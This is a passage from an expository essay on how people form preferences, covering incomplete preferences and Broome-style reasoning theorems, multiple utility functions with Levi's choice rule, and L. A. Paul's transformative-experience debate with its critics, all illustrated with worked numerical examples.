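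In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to observe more directly what comes to mind. They asked 52 people in one experiment and 51 in another to keep typing possible outcomes of two gambles, as if playing them repeatedly, and then to choose between them. Participants typed rare outcomes too often and common ones too seldom, although their first responses did not show this bias. They also avoided typing the same outcome twice in a row, and tended to choose the gamble whose typed outcomes were better on average.

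Imagining a rare outcome too often could make a gamble look much better than it is. Suppose one option pays £2 for certain, while another has a 99 per cent chance of paying £1 and a 1 per cent chance of paying £101, so it is also worth £2 on average. Someone who imagines playing the second option 20 times and winning £101 just once gets an average of £6, which makes it look three times as good as the first.

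The experiment supports the general idea that what comes to mind depends on what came before. It is weaker evidence for query theory, because avoiding repetition is different from blocking opposing reasons. Participants also had written descriptions of the gambles, so, unlike someone imagining an unfamiliar food, they did not have to recall any outcomes from their own lives.

### Predicting enjoyment

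A person who imagines tea jelly is trying to predict how much she will enjoy it. Weber and Johnson use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term "predicted utility" for such forecasts, as opposed to the utility people later experience. Predicted and experienced utility can differ even if she remembers tea and jelly perfectly, because the ingredients may taste different together. Her memories may also be a poor sample, for example if she can think only of the jelly at birthday parties.

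In the experiment with the 13 new foods, the average value that people gave to the foods they imagined in the scanner did not differ significantly between those who had tasted them and those who had not. This doesn't show that the second group imagined the foods accurately, because individual errors can cancel out in an average. If half of the people who had not tasted tea jelly valued it at £1 more than they would have after a taste, and the other half at £1 less, the average would be exactly right although everyone was wrong. To measure individual errors, researchers would have to ask the same people to predict how much they would enjoy a food and then let them eat it.

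Hunger could cause another kind of error. Participants had not eaten for five hours when they bid for the foods. A hungry person may give extra weight to how filling a dessert is and then, if she eats it after a large dinner, wonder why she wanted it. Her memories of the ingredients could be accurate and her preference could follow from them, but the preference would fit how hungry she was when she imagined the dessert rather than when she ate it.

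Tasting a dessert is easy and would correct many of these errors. A person deciding whether to move to a new city can also imagine it from remembered parts, such as a street she knows and a climate she experienced on holiday, but she cannot try living there for ten years before she decides.

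## Reasoning from the preferences one already has

A woman deciding whether to move to a new city can't try living there for ten years first, but she may already have preferences that bear on the decision. Suppose she would rather live in the new city than in her sister's town, and in her sister's town than at home, but has never compared the new city with home. She can still conclude that she prefers the new city to home, without imagining her life there.

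Economists usually assume that rational people have transitive preferences (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C), but they seldom explain how anyone comes to have them. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2009), the philosopher John Broome asks how a rational person could bring her preferences to satisfy conditions like transitivity. He thinks any such process would be reasoning. He also suggests that rationality may not require a condition that people have no way to satisfy. This matters most for completeness, the condition that a person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. If people cannot reason their way to completeness, someone with a gap in her preferences may not be making a mistake.

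### Forming a preference and discovering one

Broome describes reasoning as a mental process that starts from some of a person's attitudes, which include beliefs, intentions and preferences, and follows a rule to reach a new one. In *Précis* (2015), a summary of his book on reasoning, he explains that a reasoner works with the contents of her attitudes, such as what she believes or intends. She also has to keep track of the kind of attitude, because she can expect or intend the same trip to Venice.

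People who reason in words need some way to mark these differences. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, report that Broome, following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, marks preferences with the word "rather". The woman might form a new preference by saying to herself, "Rather the new city than my sister's town. Rather my sister's town than home. So, rather the new city than home."

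She might instead say, "I prefer the new city to my sister's town, and my sister's town to home, so I prefer the new city to home." Now she is reasoning about her preferences, and she forms a belief about them. The belief may be false, because both premises can be true before she has formed any preference between the new city and home. A friend could reason the same way, with "she" in place of "I", and would learn or guess something about the woman without changing what she prefers.

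Dietrich and Staras describe this as the difference between forming an attitude and discovering one. Only reasoning of the "rather" kind forms a new preference. They find it ironic that people can discover their attitudes by reasoning only if those attitudes already follow some pattern, such as transitivity, whereas reasoning that forms attitudes helps people whose attitudes don't yet follow it.

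In Broome's view, correct reasoning is permitted but not required, so the woman doesn't reason badly if she stops before the last sentence. She may also reach the last sentence, notice that she has no wish to leave home, and begin to doubt one of the preferences she started from.

### Rules that only add

In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) put Broome's question in a form they could answer with proofs. They point out that Leonard Savage wanted to use the axioms of decision theory to police his own decisions for consistency. That seems to presuppose that he could reason his way to satisfying them.

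In their model, a person's constitution, *C*, is the set of all the attitudes she has at a given time. A reasoning rule consists of a set of premise attitudes, *P*, and a conclusion attitude, *c*. If she has every attitude in *P*, the rule adds *c*:

*C* becomes *C* ∪ {*c*} if *P* ⊆ *C*, and otherwise stays the same

In the woman's case, *P* contains her preferences for the new city over her sister's town and for her sister's town over home, and *c* is a preference for the new city over home. A person's reasoning system is the set of all the rules she follows. She applies them until they produce no new preferences.

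A rule can never remove an attitude or start from the fact that the woman lacks one. Dietrich and colleagues take both restrictions from Broome's view that reasoning is conscious and explicit. The woman can express a preference to herself with "rather", but she has no words that express the lack of one. If she says "I have no preference", she expresses a belief.

The model distinguishes three kinds of requirement that a theory of rationality might place on people:

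| Requirement | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| closedness | if you have certain attitudes, have a particular further one | if you prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, prefer *x* to *z* |
| consistency | don't have all of certain attitudes at once | don't prefer both *x* to *y* and *y* to *x* |
| completeness | have at least one of certain attitudes | prefer *x* to *y*, prefer *y* to *x*, or be indifferent |

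A reasoning system achieves a requirement if everyone who follows the system ends up satisfying the requirement, whatever attitudes they start with. A constitution, or set of attitudes, is consistent if a fully rational person could have all the attitudes in it, perhaps along with others. A reasoning system preserves consistency if it never makes a consistent constitution inconsistent.

### What reasoning can and cannot guarantee

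Dietrich and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of requirement. For closedness, they show that some reasoning system achieves every requirement and preserves consistency. The proof uses one rule for each requirement. If a person's constitution is consistent, some fully rational constitution contains it. That rational constitution satisfies all the closedness requirements, so it includes every conclusion the rules could add. The rules therefore never give her an attitude that conflicts with her others.

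A system with a separate rule for every requirement would be far too large for anyone to remember. Smaller systems lead to the same conclusions in more steps. Someone who has ranked ten cities, each above the next, can conclude that she prefers the first to the last by using the ordinary transitivity rule eight times. With a special rule for chains of ten, she could do it in one step, but she would have to remember that rule too.

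According to the theorem about consistency, no reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement. A person who already has a forbidden combination of attitudes can satisfy the requirement only by losing one of them, and reasoning rules can add attitudes but not remove them. The car buyer discussed earlier preferred the Ferrari to the van, the van to the small car, and the small car to the Ferrari. If she reasons by transitivity, she also comes to prefer the Ferrari to the small car, the van to the Ferrari, and the small car to the van, so she ends up preferring each car to both of the others.

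Reasoning can still help her indirectly. She might conclude that she ought not to prefer the small car to the Ferrari, and the preference might then fade. Or a preference she has thought through might displace one she had formed without noticing. But in both cases an automatic process removes the old preference, and Broome too relies on such processes to prevent contradictory beliefs.

The theorem about completeness matters most for new options. Some reasoning system achieves every completeness requirement, but no system that preserves consistency can achieve such a requirement if each attitude that would satisfy it could conflict with other attitudes. Preferences and indifference can conflict in this way. For example, a preference for the new city over home conflicts with the opposite preference, with indifference, and with some combinations of preferences about other places.

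The easiest way to guarantee that nobody has a gap between the new city and home is a rule without premises, such as "always prefer the new city to home". Now suppose a second woman prefers home to her sister's town, and her sister's town to the new city, and hasn't yet compared home with the new city. The rule gives her a cycle:

new city ≻ home ≻ sister's town ≻ new city

The second woman's original preferences were each reasonable and were consistent with one another. The opposite rule, "always prefer home to the new city", would suit her but would make the first woman's preferences cyclic. A rule that made everyone indifferent would conflict with both women's preferences.

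More elaborate rules don't avoid the problem. A system that guarantees completeness has to give even someone with no attitudes at all a preference or indifference between the two places. Suppose it leads this person to prefer the new city. They reached that preference without any premises, so everyone else who follows the system will reach it too, including the woman whose other preferences favour home. To exempt her, the system would need a rule that applies only to people who lack such preferences, and no rule can start from the lack of an attitude.

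Dietrich and colleagues show that adding premises doesn't help unless they rule out the conflict. A more careful rule might tell people to prefer the new city to home if they prefer both to their sister's town. But someone who prefers both to her sister's town could also prefer home to a village by the sea, and the village to the new city. Following the rule would give her a cycle too.

People can still reason to a preference about a new option without contradicting the theorem. Both women can do so by transitivity, though they reach opposite conclusions. Each can do this only because she has already compared the new city with her sister's town. If she hadn't compared the city with anything, she couldn't apply transitivity to it.

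### Counting the ways to fill a gap

One way to measure how much a person's preferences leave open is to count their completions, the full rankings that keep all of her preferences and fill every gap. Suppose a third woman prefers her sister's town to home and has not compared the new city with either. If she allows ties, she can complete her ranking in five ways. The table shows each with one possible utility function.

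| Where she puts the new city | *u*(sister's town) | *u*(home) | *u*(new city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above both | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| level with her sister's town | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| between the two | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| level with home | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| below both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose she now compares the new city with her sister's town. If she prefers the new city or is indifferent, only one completion remains, and in it she prefers the new city to home. If she prefers her sister's town, three completions remain, and she still has to compare the new city with home. So one comparison may be enough, but she can't know in advance whether it will be.

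In general, if she has ranked *n* options without ties, a new one can go above all of them, below all of them, or between two neighbours, which makes *n* + 1 places. It can also tie with any of the *n* options, for a total of 2*n* + 1. The smoky cake could therefore take nine positions among four combinations of properties.

She needs few comparisons if she chooses them well. With seven ranked places, the new city has 15 possible positions. If she compares it with the middle place and isn't indifferent, seven positions remain. Comparing it with the middle of the remaining places reduces these to three, and one more comparison leaves a single position. She makes at most three comparisons, and the rest follow by transitivity. But she cannot derive those three from her ranking of the seven places, so she has to get them some other way, for example from the properties of the new city, from similar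 places she has lived in, or from imagining life there.

With several new options, the number of ways to complete a ranking grows much faster. If the third woman is considering two new cities, she can complete her ranking in 12 ways without ties, or 31 with them. With ten new cities, there are more than 239 million ways, even without ties.

Completions also give an exact test of what follows from a person's preferences. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial ranking of this kind can be extended to a full one. Suppose a person has drawn every conclusion she can by transitivity and still has a gap between *x* and *y*. She can add a preference for *x* without creating a cycle, and by Szpilrajn's theorem she can then fill the remaining gaps. The same is true if she adds a preference for *y* instead, so no valid reasoning from her existing preferences alone could close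 the gap.

She can often draw more conclusions if she accepts further conditions. When the agent who ranked smoky cakes assumed that each property counts separately, she ruled out most of her completions, possibly including the one that best fitted her tastes.

### Many utility functions instead of one

Completions also explain how theorists can represent a person with gaps by a set of utility functions. As *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) defines this kind of representation, a set *U* represents her preferences if

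*x* ≿ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*

As before, *x* ≿ *y* means that she considers *x* at least as good as *y*. If each function assigns *x* the same number as *y*, she is indifferent between them. If one function ranks *x* higher and another ranks *y* higher, she has a gap.

The top and bottom rows of the table are enough to represent the third woman. Both rank her sister's town above home, so she prefers the town. They rank the new city differently, so she has a gap between it and each of the other places. Either row alone would give her a definite view of the new city that she doesn't have.

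In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann proposed representing a person's preferences between lotteries with a single function that keeps all of those preferences and also ranks the pairs she has left unranked. If she picks the lottery to which the function assigns the highest number, she won't prefer any other on offer. But the numbers alone don't show which comparisons are hers and which the theorist has added. A set of functions preserves this information.

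A function in such a set need not correspond to a completion. Suppose two flats have the same rent but one gets more light, and a tenant's preferences are represented by two functions, one scoring only rent and the other only light. Together, the functions imply that she prefers the brighter flat, because it scores higher on light and the same on rent. But the rent function alone scores the flats equally, so it doesn't reflect her preference. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) describes a stricter kind of set, in which every function must score one option above another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. With this restriction, each function gives a completion.

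The functions in a set can also represent different ways of weighing the same properties. For example, they could use the two sets of weights that fitted every cake ranking the agent had made but ranked the healthy cake and the sweet, smoky one differently.

When outcomes are uncertain, gaps in an agent's preferences may come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes. If the patient who didn't know which drug would make her drowsy has no single estimate of the risk, a theorist would represent her preferences with one utility function and several probability functions. Another patient may know the risk but be unsure how to weigh drowsiness against pain, so the theorist would need several utility functions. A test result could settle the first patient's preference, but it wouldn't help the second,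 who already knows the risk.

### Choosing with more than one utility function

When an agent has several utility functions, each may rank a different option highest. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values against one another. In his view, a rational choice only has to be "admissible", or permissible, rather than best. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* states that an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility for at least one permitted pair of a probability function and a utility function. When the outcomes are certain, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one of the utility functions.

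For example, suppose that the student who is torn between law and philosophy has two utility functions, one for each way of weighing income against interesting ideas, and that she could also become a schoolteacher.

| Career | If income counts more | If ideas count more |
|---|---|---|
| law | 10 | 2 |
| law with a raise | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| philosophy | 2 | 10 |
| school teaching | 4 | 4 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the original one, so she prefers it. But only one of them ranks the legal careers above philosophy, so the raise doesn't settle whether she prefers law to philosophy.

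If all four careers are open to her, Levi's rule permits philosophy and law with the raise. It excludes law without the raise, which is second best even if income counts more. It also excludes school teaching, although she doesn't prefer any of the other careers to it. For instance, law is better than teaching if income counts more, but worse if ideas do. A more lenient rule would permit any option unless she prefers another available one, so it would let her teach.

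The choice between the rules depends partly on whether the two columns include every way of weighing careers that she takes seriously. She might also take seriously an equal mixture of the two functions, under which teaching still scores 4, while philosophy scores 6 and law with the raise scores 6.1. But if teaching had scored 7 in both columns, it would come first under the mixture, and Levi's rule would permit it. Someone who wants to allow sensible compromises can therefore accept Levi's rule, provided she includes the mixtures.

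The rule also requires every function in the set to preserve the agent's strict preferences. Otherwise, the tenant with separate functions for rent and light could choose the darker flat because it ties for best on rent, even though she prefers the lighter one.

Levi's rule determines which careers the student may choose, but it doesn't give her a preference between the two that remain. She can become a lawyer without preferring law, and the gap in her preferences will remain unless a new experience or argument changes which utility functions she takes seriously.

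### How much depends on Broome's view of reasoning

Dietrich and colleagues accept that their negative results depend on Broome's account of reasoning. If people can also reason from and towards the absence of attitudes, they can satisfy requirements of all three kinds. For example, a person might then follow a rule of coming to prefer the new city to home if she has no preference between them and is not indifferent either.

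Even with this rule, an agent has to finish reasoning by transitivity first, and do so again each time she fills a gap. The woman who prefers home to her sister's town and her sister's town to the new city has no preference between home and the new city until she infers one. If she applied the rule before inferring it, she would end up with the same cycle as before.

Dietrich and Staras explain why such a rule doesn't fit Broome's account. A person cannot bring an absence to mind. She can only form the belief that something is absent, and they think she does so by introspection, which is more like observing than inferring. The definition of a rule allows her to use this belief as a premise, but she would then be reasoning partly from beliefs about her own attitudes, which Broome doesn't think reasoning needs. Her belief that she had no preference would also become false as soon as she formed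 one, an oddity that Dietrich and Staras notice in similar reasoning about intentions.

If we set these worries aside and let people reason from a lack of preference, they could fill every gap consistently, but their existing preferences still wouldn't determine how. The third woman, who prefers her sister's town to home, could use the rule "if you have no view about two places, prefer the one that comes first in the alphabet". If she first compares the new city with her sister's town, she prefers the new city, since *n* comes before *s*, and transitivity then puts it above home too. If she first compares home with the new city, she prefers home, and transitivity puts the new city last. Both rankings are complete and free of cycles, and both keep her original preference, but she has invented the other preferences in each.

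Broome's restriction explains why a person cannot safely fill every gap in her preferences by rule, but the gaps are there because her existing preferences don't cover every option. A more permissive view of reasoning would let her fill them in an orderly way, without making her existing preferences imply anything more about a city they don't cover.

It seems harsh to call a person irrational for a gap in her preferences that reasoning cannot close. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that rationality could require her to either prefer one option or be indifferent without settling which. They note that the philosopher Daniel Hausman would drop completeness as a requirement of rationality. But they are reluctant to drop every requirement of this kind, because a person who has to act needs to form some intention, even when two options are equally good.

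Accepting that preferences can have gaps would also change how researchers explain some apparently irrational choices. People sometimes choose *x* over *y* in one setting and *y* over *x* in another, even though the settings differ only in a detail such as which option looks like the status quo. Some even pay a small premium for their choice both times. Behavioural economists often explain such reversals by assuming that the person has a stable preference but that temptation or a mental shortcut keeps her from acting on it. In an earlier draft of their paper, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) suggest that she may have no preference between the options and make no error in reasoning. Automatic processes that are sensitive to the setting would then settle her choice.

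The premium fits this explanation better than it fits indifference. It would lead an indifferent person to choose the cheaper option, but it need not do so for someone with a gap, just as the raise didn't settle the student's choice. The premium doesn't rule out a temporary preference produced by the setting, however, and the draft reports no experiment that could distinguish this from a gap.

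## Options whose experience cannot be imagined beforehand

Someone who has tasted both tea and jelly can imagine tea jelly, but she can't imagine an experience unlike any she has had. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some of life's biggest decisions involve experiences of this kind, and her main example is the decision whether to have a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) concludes that people cannot rationally choose whether to have a child on the basis of what they think it would be like.

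### Paul's argument

Many couples try to decide by picturing life with a child and life without one, and asking which they would like better. A decision theorist would describe them as comparing the expected utilities of the two lives. Paul thinks this method breaks down because they have no way to supply one of the utilities. Her argument has four premises:

1. The chooser wants to decide by what each option would be like for her.
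2. One of the options involves an experience that she cannot imagine until she has had it.
3. If she cannot imagine an experience, she cannot rationally judge its subjective value, meaning how good it would be for her to live through it.
4. If she cannot judge that value, she cannot rationally choose in the way she wanted to.

Paul supports the second premise with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour from books. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then, Paul adds, she can't tell whether the experience will delight or terrify her.

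A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is a more trivial case. Paul contrasts it with an ordinary restaurant choice between steak and an unfamiliar seafood dish. A diner who has eaten decent steak and both good and bad seafood can put a value on each possible dinner. But a visitor to Australia who has never eaten anything like Vegemite can't compare it with marmalade this way. Labeling the possible outcomes "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" doesn't help her, because she doesn't know how intense either experience would be. She also can't use a cautious rule such as picking the option with the best worst outcome, which requires knowing how bad the worst outcome is.

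Paul thinks that having a first child is an even stronger example than tasting Vegemite of an experience that can't be imagined beforehand. Before the birth, a parent has never seen or touched a newborn of her own, and looking after a niece doesn't produce the same hormonal changes or attachment. Parenthood may also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if only having it can teach a person what it is like, and "personally transformative" if it changes who she is, for example by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is normally only epistemically transformative.

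A prospective parent might guess the value of parenthood correctly, but in Paul's view the guess would be lucky rather than rational.

Paul's argument is about forming preferences as well as choosing. In a talk on the same theme as her book's opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), she describes someone choosing between pineapple and durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for breakfast. If this person has never tasted durian, in a sense she can't have a preference between the two tastes. She has a preference gap that thinking harder about either fruit won't close.

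### Treating the unknown value as a risk

The usual reply is that decision theorists already know how to deal with ignorance. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, suggests treating a chooser's uncertainty about her own utilities like uncertainty about the weather. She lists the utility functions she might turn out to have, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and judges how likely each would be if she chose option *A*. If nothing else is uncertain, the expected utility of *A* is

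*EU*(*A*) = *p*₁*u*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*u*₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ(*A*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability of *uᵢ*.

Suppose an agent would get a utility of 5 from staying as she is. She can't imagine the new experience, but she thinks its utility is equally likely to be 0 or 12. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, so she prefers it to staying as she is, even without imagining it. She would have the same preference as long as the chance of 12 was above 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

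Pettigrew argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can list the possible utilities without knowing what the experience is like, because they are only numbers. She can then collect evidence about which number is correct, as she would for any other factual question. For instance, she might read that 70 per cent of a large random sample of people like her gave parenthood a high utility and 30 per cent a low one. If high means 12 and low means 0, the expected utility of parenthood is 8.4.

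Someone who relies on other people's reports of an experience still has to decide which of those people are like her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes this difficulty, which the philosopher Sarah Moss raised. Suppose that half of all people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should use the second figure rather than the first. If a miraculous birth is worth 12 to her and any other is worth 0, the expected utility of giving birth falls from 6 to 1.2. But if she can't rule out belonging to some other group with unusual results, Moss would say that she doesn't know her chances of a miraculous birth.

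### Learning how good something is without knowing what it is like

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the third premise in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They agree that no one can fully know beforehand what a transformative experience is like, but deny that this stops people from estimating its value. Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement doesn't know what it is like, yet she can tell that it would be bad for her.

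They describe three ways to make such estimates. The first is testimony. Suppose a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors a very rare experience. Entry is free, and all of the thousands who have entered valued the experience greatly. Mary has good reason to expect that she will value it too, although nobody has told her what happens inside.

Agents can also judge whether an unfamiliar experience is pleasant by watching how others behave. An onlooker can see that a dog bounding along a beach with its tail wagging is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Likewise, Mary could watch a film of a cheerful drunk and infer that being drunk can be pleasant, even if she has never had a drink.

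The third way is to look for partial resemblances to past experiences. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so a person who has hated soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies can expect to dislike it. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and doesn't mind the messy parts has some evidence about whether he would like being a father. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (Sharadin, 2015) adds that what an experience is like for people depends on what they are like and on facts they can find out beforehand. For example, a prospective parent can learn how much sleep new parents lose, and she may know from her student days how she copes with too little.

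Dougherty and colleagues also point out that if Paul's third premise were true, hardly any decision would be rational, because almost any decision could lead to some new experience. For example, if Mary accepts a date, there is some small chance that she will eventually become a parent. To calculate the expected utility of going, she would have to put a value on parenthood, which Paul thinks she can't do.

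According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers the argument from resemblance by allowing that some people have had experiences so similar to parenthood that they already know what it is like, but she says that becoming a parent is then not epistemically transformative for them. This protects her general claim but narrows it. How many prospective parents it covers depends on how much people can learn about parenthood from babysitting or bringing up a younger brother.

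Paul also accepts that testimony can supply information about value, but in *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) she argues that a chooser needs more than this. A man blind from birth who is told that green will be his favourite colour after an operation still doesn't know what seeing green is like. The operation may also change his relationships and, at least at first, make it harder for him to get around. Paul thinks that knowing what the new life is like would help him understand why these disruptions are worth bearing.

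### Whose values are they?

Paul's other worry about relying on testimony is that it is inauthentic. Roughly, she thinks people should make such choices from their own point of view. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because surveys show that people without children are better off. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally would set her own feelings aside.

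The real surveys are less decisive than Sally's. One analysis that Paul cites found that no group of parents, whether divided by income, education or marital status, reported greater emotional well-being than people without children. Another study found that fathers were more satisfied with life but mothers were not.

Dougherty and colleagues see nothing strange in Sally's decision, because she has learned something about how parenthood would suit her and has changed her mind. Pettigrew makes a similar point by comparing two people. One obeys a moral code whose values she doesn't share, so she is using somebody else's utilities. The other uses a survey to predict her own utilities. She would stop relying on the survey if she learned that the respondents disagreed with her about everything else, which shows that she was never simply following the majority.

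Villiger (2024) reports in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that Paul concedes that scientific evidence can be a basis for an authentic choice when it is very clear, as it is for the long-term harm of taking heroin.

Evidence about parenthood is rarely so clear, and Dougherty and colleagues accept that this causes problems. In one of their examples, Mary reads that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting. Her pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and her guards say it is nothing special. She might be able to say only that her chance of loving it is between 30 and 60 per cent. If loving it is worth 12 and not loving it 0, its expected utility is between 3.6 and 7.2. It could be better or worse than a familiar fruit worth 5, so she again has a preference gap.

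This gap comes from poor evidence, which people can also have about familiar things. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next item is to be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like.

Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative experiences no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is some evidence against treating first-time parents as a special case, though people could be equally poor at predicting their feelings about both kinds of experience.

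### Refusing the unknown

In the numerical example, the new experience had an expected utility of 6 and staying had 5, so a chooser who stays breaks the rule of maximising expected utility. The philosopher John Collins thinks it can be rational to refuse an experience because it is unknown, and that replies like Pettigrew's don't sufficiently allow for this.

The usual way of measuring utilities already takes caution into account, so a decision theorist who uses it can't answer that she is merely cautious. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that theorists fix the utility of an outcome by finding a gamble that the person likes exactly as much. On a scale from 0 to 12, staying gets a 5 if she is indifferent between staying for sure and a 5-in-12 chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. If she then turns down a 6-in-12 chance in order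 to stay, she contradicts herself. But to compare staying with the gamble, she would already need preferences about outcomes she can't imagine, so this method brings back Paul's problem.

Randell also objects to the method because the risk itself can be part of what makes an experience valuable. A climb with no danger would be a different experience, and mountaineers might not value it as much. If people can value a risk for its own sake, they can presumably also dislike one for its own sake. Suppose our chooser dislikes not knowing what the new experience will be like, and this lowers its utility by 2 however it turns out. Its expected utility is then 4, so she prefers to stay.

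Collins instead proposes letting the utility of the unknown experience be indeterminate, as in Levi's theory, where an option is permissible if it is best under at least one of the person's utility functions. Staying is best if the new experience is worth 0, and the new experience is best if it is worth 12. If she has no probabilities for these two values, she may choose either option. Refusing and accepting are then equally rational, so refusing doesn't show that she prefers the familiar option.

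### Does anyone have to imagine the outcome?

Some critics think Paul asks for a kind of deliberation that decision theory never required. Villiger identifies three assumptions behind Paul's argument: that utilities are real mental states people consult when they deliberate, that what an outcome is like to experience matters greatly to the decisions she discusses, and that people have to imagine the experience to find out how good it would be.

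Many decision theorists reject the first assumption. They start with a person's preferences and use a utility function only to represent them. On their view, Sally can rationally prefer to have a child, without first working out the utility of doing so, as long as this preference is consistent with her others. Pettigrew agrees that Paul's challenge doesn't affect this version of decision theory, but adds that this version leaves people with nothing to say when someone asks them to justify a preference.

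This criticism may protect decision theory, but it doesn't help a person who has no preference yet. Paul uses this point in her reply to Collins, who argued that she must be treating utilities as facts beyond a person's preferences. She denies this, saying that if utilities merely reflect preferences, then someone who can't grasp what an outcome is like lacks the desires and beliefs that a real preference requires.

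Other critics attack the second assumption. Bykvist and Stefánsson say that Paul's problem arises only for "texture fetishists", who care mostly about how an outcome feels. A couple might want a child because they think family life is worthwhile, whatever it feels like. Paul replies that the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. If the couple's other reasons add up to 3 in favour, and the experience could be worth anything from −20 to 20, then knowing the 3 doesn't help them much. She accepts that other reasons can settle the matter when the stakes are smaller, so a tourist could rationally try Vegemite for a large enough payment.

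### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still choose rationally. *Becoming a Vampire* imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends have all done it and love it but say no human can understand what it is like. Paul suggests that the person ask whether they want to discover who they would become, rather than how much they would enjoy it. Her 2019 reply applies the same idea to parenthood. She says people who choose to become parents do so to discover a new self and a new way of living, and people who decline are choosing to keep their current life and self.

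On this proposal, the chooser can derive a preference from how curious she is and how attached she is to her present life. She can know both of these even if she does not know how much she would like being a parent.

Few philosophers have found this convincing, and Villiger lists three reasons. First, Paul says that the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh a couple's other reasons, so it should also be able to outweigh their curiosity. Second, the kind of value that discovery has is unclear. If the value lies in how the new experience feels, nobody can know it in advance, and if it doesn't, it is another reason of the kind Paul thinks insufficient. Third, curiosity doesn't help someone choose between two transformative experiences, such as parenthood and a religious vocation, since she would discover something either way.

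The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the moral objection that having a child to find out what it is like shows little concern for the child. Paul could answer that choosing out of any kind of self-interest has the same fault.

### Present and later preferences

Even perfect testimony might not be enough to make the choice, because an experience can change the preferences people use to judge it. Paul notes that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but this isn't a good reason to have one. Similarly, vampires may love being vampires only because the change has given them a vampire's tastes. Someone deciding whether to become one has to settle whether her present or her later preferences should count.

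Pettigrew's proposal is to count both. If a person's utilities for an option *A* at different times in her life are *u*₁(*A*) to *u*ₙ(*A*), then the utility she should use now is a weighted sum:

*U*(*A*) = β₁*u*₁(*A*) + β₂*u*₂(*A*) + … + βₙ*u*ₙ(*A*)

The weight β for each time expresses how much she takes her values at that time into account.

In his example, a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child. She now values time with friends more than time with family, but she knows adopting would reverse this. The table gives invented utilities for her present self and the later self each choice would produce.

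| Choice | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| adopt | 2 | 9 |
| don't adopt | 6 | 6 |

If she weights her present and later selves equally, adopting scores 5.5 and not adopting scores 6, so she stays childless. If she gives her later self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores higher, at 7.25, so she adopts.

Her values don't obviously determine how much weight to give each self. She might give more weight to selves that resemble her present one. Pettigrew observes that this would spare a left-wing voter from deferring to the right-wing person she may become. But it would also lead the woman to discount her later self merely because that self would be a parent, which he regards as a kind of chauvinism. Asking which values she wants to have doesn't easily solve this problem, because adopting a child would probably change her answer too.

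One objection is that the weighted sum makes sense only if the woman can compare the two selves' utilities on a common scale. Doubling all of the adoptive mother's utilities would leave her preferences as a mother unchanged. But with equal weights, adopting would now score 10 instead of 5.5, so by this rule she should adopt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* likens the difficulty to that of dividing resources between different people, since both require comparing values across minds that have no access to one another. Pettigrew has since proposed a way of matching the scales, though philosophers still disagree about whether any such method works. Without one, giving each self a weight of one half doesn't determine how much her later self should count.

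## Outcomes that had not been thought of before

A prospective parent can name the outcome that she cannot imagine. The tenant who compared two flats could have imagined having to move out, but she did not consider that a landlord might sell the building, so the possibility of moving did not affect her preference.

Standard decision theory cannot describe her situation. It starts with complete lists of outcomes and of states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and it treats an option as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Learning can only shorten the list of states. When the agent gets new information, she crosses off the states it excludes and scales up the probabilities of the others, which is called Bayesian updating. A sale that she gave a probability of zero stays at zero, but if she hadn't thought of a sale at all, it has no probability to scale and no utility.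 Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for thinking of an option, outcome or possibility for the first time.

### New acts, new outcomes and finer descriptions

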